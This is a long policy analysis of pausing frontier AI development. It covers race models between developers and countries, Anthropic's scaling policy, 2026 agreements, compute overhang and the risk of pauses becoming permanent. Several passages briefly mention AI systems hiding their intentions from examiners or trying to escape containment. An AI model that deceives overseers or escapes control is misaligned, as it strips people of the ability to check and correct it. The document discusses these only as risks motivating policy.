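Gan tests a milder version of Bostrom's assumptions. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months, pausing at the start is still best. If half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final models, the best time to pause moves only to month 2.1. If both are true, it moves to month 9.2, and a 12-month pause leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 30 percent.

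The two positions are closer than they seem, because Gan's earliest pause begins when AI can already do all software engineering. Bostrom's first phase can last up to 20 years, so a pause that is early for Gan may come near the end of that phase. Gan's results don't support stopping many years before AI can do all software engineering.

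## Losing the lead to less careful developers

If only some developers slow down, advanced AI may arrive almost as soon, but from a different developer. People who want careful developers to stay ahead fear that a careful company or country in the lead will slow down to work on safety, and that a less careful rival will catch up and launch first. They worry that the rival's choices would then shape how other developers work, what the law requires and which values AI systems act on, and that it would be too late to change those choices by the time anyone wanted to.

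Each step of this argument needs evidence. The leader must be much more careful than the rival, in practice as well as in words. If both would launch at about the same risk, it hardly matters for safety which one goes first. The rival must also be able to keep moving when the leader slows, which is doubtful if it progresses mainly by copying the leader. Finally, the first system must be able to stop later ones or protect people from them, because, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, a country that lost the race might still build its own superintelligence.

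Some evidence suggests that early movers set norms. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its models' capabilities to the safeguards they would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this kind became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The claim that such choices are hard to reverse has less support. Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in that policy less than two and a half years later. Legislators can amend laws, and developers can train their next model on different values. A first mover's choices would be permanent mainly if superintelligence gave its owner enough power to stop everyone else from changing them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a disagreement about whether it would. Some writers think the first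 country to build superintelligence could take over the world. The political scientist James Fearon replies that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces, and others expect spies to remove any advantage quickly. If a careless launch killed everyone, the loss would be permanent whatever happened to the norms.

### Spending a lead on safety

A leading developer can stop or slow down and stay ahead if it resumes in time. It might use the time to test a finished system, move computing power from capability research to safety, or make the model harder to steal. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If the danger is obvious by then, the competitor might agree to stop too, perhaps under pressure from its government, and the pause could last longer.

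If its rival keeps the same pace, a developer with a six-month lead can delay its launch by about six months before losing the lead. This is true whether the developer stops or only slows down. If it continues at half speed, the rival takes a year to catch up, but the developer's launch is delayed by only six months.

In Bostrom's scenario from an earlier section, three months of work on a finished system reduce launch risk from 20 to about 15 percent. Suppose that a less careful rival would launch at a risk of 40 percent, and that the leader would certainly launch first without a three-month pause. The pause then reduces the overall risk if the rival's chance of launching first is below 20 percent. At exactly 20 percent, the average risk is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 40 = 20 percent, the same as without the pause. If the rival's launch risk were only 25 percent, the pause would reduce the overall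 risk if the chance of being overtaken were below 50 percent. If the rival's launch risk were 20 percent or less, the pause could not increase the overall risk.

Slowing down alone is self-defeating when a rival is both close behind and much more dangerous. Most people who make this argument have better evidence that the rival is close behind than that it is much more dangerous.

### How large the leads are

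The leading American companies are only months apart, as Bostrom noted, and their order changes often. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis announced that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place in its rankings. Such rankings cover public models, but companies use some models internally before releasing them, so a company may not know whether it has a lead that would let it slow down.

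The gap between the United States and China is somewhat larger. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. This is a short lead given that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training. The institute attributes much of China's success to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Without it, the American lead would be about 13 months, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026). China rejects the accusation that its developers use distillation aggressively and maliciously.

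If the institute is right, an American pause might last longer than the measured lead suggests, because a company that paused and kept its newest model private would give its rivals less to copy. They could still learn from the models already on sale, so the company probably wouldn't get the whole 13 months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimated the size of one of China's largest AI data centres in November 2026. Its *Huawei Horinger* puts the computing power of the site, in Inner Mongolia, at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. The site now has only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips, and Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's.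 The shortage should last for years. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China will be able to supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

But comparing single sites understates China's computing capacity. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese organisations have access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, more than 50 times the capacity of the Huawei site. About a million of these are in foreign data centres that Chinese customers use over the internet. Even a 16-fold advantage in chips currently produces a lead of only about half a year.

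Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and should therefore make the lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher of Chinese AI policy, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from any of them. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI, because people who fear losing can always find some area where China seems to be catching up.

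How a country gets its lead also matters. If a developer speeds up, gains three months on its rivals, and then pauses for three months, it launches on the same date as it would have at its original speed. It gets three months to study a finished system, which Bostrom considers the best time for safety work, but no more time in total. If its rivals speed up in response, everyone has less time. Export controls on chips lengthen the lead by slowing rivals instead, so they can provide additional time.

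### Anthropic's case

Anthropic warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic and is also one of the companies closest to building it. Its original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to study safety. The policy acknowledges that this had not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments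 "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy still contains two promises to delay, both concerning "highly capable" models, meaning AI that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Anthropic kept the section on competitors when it revised the policy in July 2026.

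The policy also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify them. Outside experts review some of these reports and publish their criticisms.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning against it, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. The signers disagree about much else, since they include both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. Among them are the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center for AI Safety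 counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Anthropic is right that a pause by one company would gain little time when its rivals are only months behind. But its new promises are much weaker than the old one. Neither binds Anthropic if even one careless competitor is close behind, which is when its critics most want someone to stop. Every other leading company could use the same reasoning, and if they all did, none would ever pause.

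The deeper disagreement is about whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the race safer. It has probably helped spread safety rules, since other frameworks and several laws followed its policy, but it may also have made competitors hurry. The question remains unsettled because nobody knows how fast or how carefully the other companies would have worked without Anthropic. Anthropic says it would prefer everyone to slow down together, so a fair test of its position is whether it supports binding limits that would also apply to itself.

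### When rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first well-known model of a race between AI developers. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. The teams also have a level of enmity e, which ranges from 0, where they don't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

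Suppose everyone can see that the best team leads the next one by Δ (delta), measured on the same scale as safety. To overtake a leader that chooses safety s, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, and this is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e) instead. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is no more than

Δ / e

so this is the most safety the leader can afford. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 percent of the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, it can double its safety, and the risk falls to 40 percent.

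The table shows the average risk of disaster when the largest possible difference in ability matters as much as the difference between full safety and none.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's ability | Risk if everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Knowing more about rivals increases the danger, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Adding teams usually increases it too. When all abilities are known, adding a third team to two bitter rivals raises the risk from 67 to 75 percent, which counts against Anthropic's decision to compete. But every team in the model has the same attitude to safety. A team that cared less about winning than the others might lower the risk, as Anthropic says it is trying to do.

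### When rivals stop together

The teams in that model choose their level of safety once, but real companies can watch each other and respond. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to make. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask when two firms would stop.

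In one model, two firms each keep improving their technology until they stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The leading firm's progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. If a year's progress raises a firm's profits by 50 percent and carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is greater than the gain, each firm wants to stop, but only if the other stops too.

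If both firms can immediately see when the other stops, they never go far past this point. Stopping first doesn't backfire there, because the firm knows its rival will notice and have no reason to go on. The firms still race further than is best for them jointly, because neither counts the profits its progress takes from the other. They also ignore the harm to everyone else. A disaster that killed eight billion people would cost the firms only their profits, so the public should want them to stop much earlier.

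Firms may take time to notice that a rival has stopped, or may suspect that the rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which racing has about a 63 percent chance of causing disaster each year, if we treat their rates as yearly. Two firms that trust each other to act rationally might race forever only if they took more than 15 years on average to notice that the other had stopped. Distrust is a bigger obstacle. If noticing takes six months, both firms always race to disaster when each thinks there is less than about an 8 percent chance that the other would ever stop. If each puts that chance at 50 percent, two firms that are both willing to stop would race forever less than 1 percent of the time.

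These numbers look encouraging mainly because the risk in the example is so high. If the yearly chance of disaster were 45 percent, each firm would need to believe there was a 19 percent chance that the other would stop, rather than 8 percent. If the firms thought the risk was only a few percent a year, they probably wouldn't want to stop at all.

Faster detection can make things worse. It lets a firm keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. With trust of about 8 percent, the firms in the example can agree to stop together if detection takes more than about 2.3 years. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they race to disaster. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

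AI may also remain dangerous after development stops, as it does in Gan's model from the previous section. Firms then have less reason to stop, because stopping doesn't remove the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that in this case the race slows only if the risk grows with further progress, so even a severe risk doesn't slow it if the risk stays constant.

The two models reach different conclusions about information because they concern different kinds of it. It is dangerous for rivals to know exactly how close they are to each other, but it usually helps if they can quickly tell whether the other has stopped. Inspectors could in principle confirm that a company's largest training run has ended without revealing how good its AI models are.

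### When a moratorium serves both countries

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to two countries that can either race to superintelligence or pause. A country that races works faster than one that pauses, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A country that pauses and still wins does so safely. Winning safely has a payoff of 1, and a catastrophe gives both countries a payoff of −C. In the harshest version, losing to a rival that stays in control has a payoff of 0.

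If the countries are equally advanced, the outcome depends on C, which is how much worse a catastrophe is than losing, divided by how good winning is. If C is below about 1.6, a joint pause would be better for both countries than a race, but each would be tempted to cheat, so they would need enforcement. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause can last without enforcement, but so can a race, because neither country wants to pause alone. Above 8.9, each country pauses whatever the other does.

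Their formulas give the following thresholds for other cases.

| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses when C is above | Pauses even if the rival races when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, losing is worth nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal countries, losing safely is worth 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal countries, twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning | always | 1.0 |
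| Its rival, with a 10% chance | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Suppose C is 2 and the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both countries raced. The leader does best to pause even though its rival keeps racing. Pausing reduces its chance of winning to 67 percent, but the drop in the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 5 percent outweighs that loss. The risk falls because only a victory by the rival is now dangerous.

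The last two rows also suggest a problem with Amodei's plan to make the American lead as large as possible. A larger lead makes it easier for the United States to pause alone, but harder to persuade China to join. To join, China would have to consider a catastrophe more than twice as bad as it would need to if the countries were equal, because an American pause would be its best opportunity to catch up.

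The model makes a pause look better than it is, because it assumes that a country that pauses will build superintelligence without risk, and it leaves out people who die during the wait. It also treats each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face elections every four years, so a short-term advantage may be more attractive to them than to the country. They also think, however, that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. By 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

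### Opportunities that haste closes

Moving fast can also destroy chances that later progress cannot restore. For now, only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and they need data centres large enough to be seen from space. An agreement among these companies and two governments might cover most of the danger. Agreeing on limits will be harder once dozens of developers have the same capabilities. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent when enmity is 0.5 and every team knows the others' abilities.

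Some of this spread cannot be reversed. Heffernan reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026 and quickly published its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can take them back. A joint US-British assessment found that Kimi K3 was well behind the newest American models at cyberattack and defence, so this release may have done little harm. But if Chinese developers stay about half a year behind and keep publishing their models, anyone with enough computers could soon have capabilities that only a few companies have today.

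Racing can also make rivals less willing to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first, and that the United States could provoke the competition it fears. A race might even lead to war. It would speed up the automation of weapons and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and either side might attack for fear that the other was about to gain a permanent advantage. AI systems are much harder to count than missiles, so the two sides could easily misjudge who was stronger.

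A pause could increase some of the same dangers. Bostrom warns that development might move to less cooperative countries or secret programmes, and that an exemption for national security would shift it from civilian companies to the armed forces. Accusations of cheating could start a conflict. These are good reasons to prefer a joint pause with inspections to one that a single country imposes on itself, but weaker reasons to put off negotiations, since most of the problems get worse as more countries and companies catch up.

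### What rivals agreed to in 2026

Recent agreements show that rivals can cooperate on AI to some extent. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America noted that this did not appear in any written statement.

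American companies have accepted more specific obligations. In September, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

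The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed in November. Six countries and ten companies promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) points out that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

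None of these agreements slows AI down. They are still useful if distrust is the main obstacle to a joint pause, because auditors and incident channels help rivals find out what the others are doing. But the agreements provide little evidence that any government would accept a limit that required it to give something up.

Bostrom suggests a limited agreement for a time when American and Chinese developers are level and neither could pause alone without falling behind. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors might check that their biggest data centres were idle. Outsiders can already do part of this work. Xataka reports that Epoch AI estimated the power of Huawei's site from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then checked the result against the size of its electrical substation and backup generators. Such images show how much computing a site can do,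 but not whether it is training a new model or serving customers, so inspectors would still need to go inside. They would also have to check data centres abroad, where the Institute for Progress expects Chinese customers to have access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027.

### Computing power that builds up during a pause

Even a pause that everyone joined could make later progress more abrupt. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year, and governments ban larger models for two years. Without the ban, developers would have doubled the size of their training runs twice, with a year to study each generation of models. When the ban ends, they can quadruple it in a single step. Better algorithms could make the jump even bigger. Bostrom calls the unused potential an overhang, and warns that the explosive advances it allows could be riskier than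 steady progress. People would also have had no chance to adapt to the weaker systems in between.

The Institute for Progress expects the computing power available to China to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If China stopped large training runs until then but kept adding chips, its developers could resume with almost twice as much computing power.

One reply is that the jump only takes developers to where they would have been without the pause, because pausing doesn't increase the computing power they have on any given date. Safety researchers will also have had two more years to prepare. The danger is therefore that developers skip the intermediate models, which matters a great deal if researchers learn mostly by studying those models, but much less if they can make progress without them. In Gan's model, a jump reduced the risk, but only if sudden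 progress is no more dangerous than gradual progress.

Companies might also buy fewer chips during a pause, because they could not use them to train larger models. This would probably reduce the overhang without removing it, because companies would still want chips to serve their customers and could use many of the same chips for training later. Governments could limit the chips themselves, but this would also slow medical research and other uses that most supporters of a pause want to protect.

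It may be better to lift the limit gradually. If governments allowed training runs to double every six months after the two-year ban, developers would take another two years to reach the level they would have reached without the ban. Researchers would have six months to study each new generation, which is less than the year they would have had without a ban but much better than a single jump. Governments would have to keep enforcing limits for two years after the ban ended, while companies with idle chips pressed them to stop.

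## Temporary pauses that become permanent

A government that can enforce limits on AI may also decide never to lift them. This report has so far assumed that a delay ends. A five-year delay would lose a small part of the future's value, but giving up superintelligence permanently could lose most of it. That could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. In 2013 Bostrom listed permanent stagnation as one type, alongside extinction.

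How much humanity would lose by abandoning superintelligence depends on what people could do without it. If they could one day settle other galaxies, humanity might still have most of its possible future. But if only superintelligence could bring the risk from wars and engineered viruses close to zero, some such catastrophe would eventually destroy a civilisation that gave it up.

### A small chance of a very large loss

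Suppose that a successful launch opens up a future of T years, each worth the same, and that permanent abandonment loses all of it. Governments plan a pause of d years, but there is a probability q that it never ends. The planned delay costs a share d/T of the future, and the risk of permanence costs a share q in expectation. The risk of permanence is the larger loss when

q > d / T

Suppose a pause is planned to last five years, but would forfeit a billion years of advanced AI's benefits if it became permanent. The expected loss from permanence is then larger than the loss from the planned delay whenever the chance of permanence is above one in 200 million. If that chance is 1 percent, the expected loss equals 10 million years of delay, or two million times the planned delay.

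This doesn't make the pause a mistake, because a reduction in launch risk is just as valuable on the same scale. If the pause lowers launch risk from p₀ to p₁, and we ignore the tiny cost of the planned delay, it is worthwhile when

q < 1 − (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)

A pause that cuts launch risk from 20 to 10 percent is worthwhile if the chance of it becoming permanent is below 11 percent. If it cuts the risk only to 18 percent, that chance must be below 2.4 percent. In both cases, the highest acceptable chance of permanence roughly equals the percentage-point reduction in launch risk.

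The calculation assumes that abandonment loses everything. If people without superintelligence could still achieve half of what a successful launch would bring, the first limit would rise from 11 to 25 percent. The calculation also assumes that "permanent" means forever. A ban repealed after 1,000 years would take up only a millionth of a billion-year future.

For people alive today, a 100-year ban is about as bad as a permanent one, since nearly all of them would die before it ended. At the current death rate, about 4 percent of them would die during a five-year pause. If the pause had more than about a 4 percent chance of outlasting everyone now alive, that risk would reduce their chances of living to see advanced AI more than the planned five years would.

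### How a pause keeps going

Barnett warned in 2023 that a short pause could become indefinite. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, though he did not find it particularly plausible that they would last forever. Bostrom's 2026 list of ways a pause could backfire includes a similar danger, that a brief moratorium becomes a "de facto permaban".

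A temporary pause could become permanent if governments postpone each date for resuming development as it arrives. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. The discomfort is immediate, and people give immediate costs far more weight than distant ones. Explaining the swimmer's behaviour with an ordinary discount rate would require a rate of about 50 percent a minute. A government could similarly make a sincere plan to resume in 2035 and then, when 2035 came, prefer 2036.

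Rational and consistent people could also postpone the launch for a long time if they were always healthy enough to wait. Heads of government and company directors are seldom very old or very sick, and those who retire are replaced by others of about the same age. In Bostrom's basic model, the resulting delay is long but usually not endless. A 50-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.4 percent chance of dying each year. If launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a committee whose members were always 50 would launch after about 18 years, when the risk reached 3 percent. Only a committee with the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds would wait forever.

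Barnett put more weight on the burden of proof. Many people who worry about AI fear that a system could hide its intentions even under close examination, and no known method can rule this out. He doubted that companies legally required to prove a system safe could do so within decades. The growing overhang of computing power would make resuming development more frightening each year. People who never cared much about extinction might also want to keep the ban, for instance to protect their jobs.

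Regulators would have their own reasons for caution, because people would blame them for approving a system that caused a disaster, but hardly ever for the patients who died because a system never reached them. Bostrom expects a moratorium that officials adopt for practical reasons to be easier to end than one that follows a mass campaign against AI, because such a campaign could stigmatise the idea of superintelligence.

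These pressures make a ban permanent only if the ban gets harder to lift over time. If a ban has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, it will last ten years on average and will certainly end eventually. If that chance starts at 10 percent but halves every year, the ban has about an 81 percent chance of never ending.

### Whether anyone could enforce a permanent ban

A national ban leaves other countries free to continue, and their progress puts pressure on the country that stopped. A tightly enforced global ban removes this pressure because, as Bostrom notes, development could not continue anywhere.

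Such a ban would have to become stricter as technology improved. Barnett pointed out that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if governments made chips 11 times as expensive, the price could return to its old level within about a decade. Algorithms improve faster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After ten years at that rate, developers could use fewer than 2 × 10^21 operations to match a model that now takes 10^26, which would put them below the level at which the paper's proposed treaty would monitor training.

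Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop some AI research as well as large training runs, because otherwise ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They also want to prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

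Barnett concludes that nobody could sustain an indefinite pause for more than a few decades without something like a global police state. He compares AI to tax havens, which persist because each country gains by offering one, and he expects the gains from building advanced AI to be much larger. He also fears that distrust and authoritarian habits would outlast the pause. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the powers created by their proposed treaty, but they think an unrestricted race threatens freedom more because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence.

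A critic of Barnett's essay replied that governments would drop the pause rather than accept surveillance on that scale. This is probably true of most democracies. It makes a permanent ban less likely, but it also means a pause would give less protection in its later years, when dangerous systems are cheaper to build.

### Earlier moratoria

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared the experiments could create bacteria that spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under rules that required stronger containment for more dangerous experiments. US authorities turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety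 accumulated.

The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months, and the scientists who started it wanted to get back to work. They could also use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory, which made mistakes less dangerous. AI developers have no equivalent safeguard for a system that might understand its containment and try to escape.

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. The pause had no end date and was to last until officials had a new policy for reviewing such work, which took them three years to write. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health made exceptions for 10 of them before lifting it in December 2017. Debate over the research continued, and in May 2025 an executive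 order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

This pause is a closer parallel to current AI proposals because it ended when officials finished a set of rules. But the government only withheld its own money. It did not have to stop privately funded laboratories or other countries, whereas private companies pay for most advanced AI.

After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months. That summer its parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022, and the last three shut down in April 2023. Barnett used this case to show how a temporary measure can become permanent, but the moratorium gave an existing anti-nuclear movement an opportunity. In 2002 Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, and it had postponed the closures only the year before Fukushima.

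In 1976 California banned new reactors until there was a federally approved way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste permanently, and nearly half a century later there still wasn't one. Wisconsin, Kentucky and West Virginia repealed similar restrictions between 2016 and 2022, but none of them has built a reactor since. The United States never had a national ban, yet its nuclear capacity has stayed roughly flat since 1990. Barnett blamed this partly on regulators who could keep tightening the rules. Cheap gas, slow growth in demand for electricity and huge cost overruns also discouraged construction, so it is hard to say how much regulation contributed.

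Restrictions can outlast their official purpose, as they did for genetically modified crops in Europe. In 1999 several European governments said they would block new approvals until the European Union had rules for labelling and tracing the crops. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and resumed approvals in 2004, mostly for imports. European farmers still grow only one such crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize. In 2015 the EU let its members opt out of growing these crops, and more than half did.

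The lasting restrictions applied to technologies that many voters disliked, in countries that had substitutes such as gas, coal and conventional seeds. The short pauses affected small groups of scientists, whose research attracted much less public opposition. AI is unpopular, like nuclear power, but a country that rejected superintelligence would have no comparable substitute and might fall far behind any country that went ahead. That should make a ban on AI harder to sustain than a ban on genetically modified maize. None of these restrictions stopped a technology everywhere. While Europe hesitated, farmers in North and South America planted modified crops on a huge scale, and China built dozens of reactors. History therefore offers good evidence that pauses can last for decades in one region, but hardly any about whether a worldwide ban could last for centuries.

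### What would end the bans now on offer

Current proposals differ greatly in what would have to happen before development could resume.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | A date at least six months later |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
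| Draft treaty, 2025 | Training runs above 10^24 operations and research towards superintelligence | Conditions for governments to settle, such as years of success in alignment research |
| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Construction of new AI data centres | A new law that protects the public from AI |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence | Only repeal |
| The same act | Development of the most advanced AI below superintelligence | Safety rules from a new federal department |

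Tens of thousands of people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the 2025 statement. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes their call for a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". The signers did not specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus or how to measure the public support they also required. If either condition went unmet, the ban could stay in place. Scientists might agree that a method works while most voters still object, or the public might want the ban lifted while experts remain divided.

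The draft treaty is more specific. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait for a strong field of alignment research with years of success in solving its problems, and for consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also suggest waiting for strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. Governments could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power, and the halt might last decades.

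The treaty itself may make these conditions hard to meet. Researchers could build a record of success only with existing models and the smaller new ones the treaty allows, and sceptics could always object that a more capable system would behave differently. Bostrom's reason for pausing late, that researchers can then study a finished system, points to the same problem. Scher and colleagues reply that stopping late is too dangerous because nobody can predict when a model will become capable of causing a catastrophe. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but want an agreement that allows for a longer one in case alignment is very hard. The United States and China would lead the treaty's council and could add other members. A small council can change the rules quickly, but if each member has a veto, any one of them could prolong the halt.

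On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill's definition of superintelligence covers AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. An earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so that version would have permanently banned AGI too.

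The pause on other advanced AI would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence existed and had issued safety rules. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. The condition for ending the pause is fairly achievable, much like the one that ended the first gain-of-function pause. But the department could prolong the pause just by working slowly, and a later Congress could underfund the department.

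The bill also bans "precursor" traits, meaning any characteristic that could lead to superintelligence, including the ability to deceive humans and the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, points out that the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate research. On that reading, companies could not legally keep some of their existing models even after the department issued its rules, so ending the pause would allow much less than it seems to. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. The bill has little chance of passing the present Congress.

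Sanders had introduced a separate bill in March, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The moratorium would last until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Congress has struggled to agree on much weaker rules, so the moratorium could last a long time even if hardly anyone wanted it to.

### Competition, expiry dates and repeal

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement. He worries more about postponement by a single dominant developer, or by an international body with broad discretion over timing. Scher and colleagues expect that, even under a global treaty, leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

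The same competition limits what a pause can achieve. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a pause shared by the United States and China would probably last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. A strict global ban works only if it suppresses competition, so its supporters can't rely on competition to end it. But the more easily development can move elsewhere, the less likely the ban is to be permanent, which is a difficulty for its opponents.

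Governments could also write an end date into the law, so that the ban lapses unless politicians vote to renew it. Without an end date, the ban stays in force when they cannot agree. If a pause expires every two years and each renewal has an 80 percent chance of passing, the pause has about a one in three chance of surviving five renewals and a 1 percent chance of surviving 20. But deadlock could also end the ban while the systems are still dangerous. Tying the end of the ban to a test avoids this, but only if someone can say in advance what evidence would pass it. California's condition on nuclear waste was clear enough, and it still kept new reactors out for decades.

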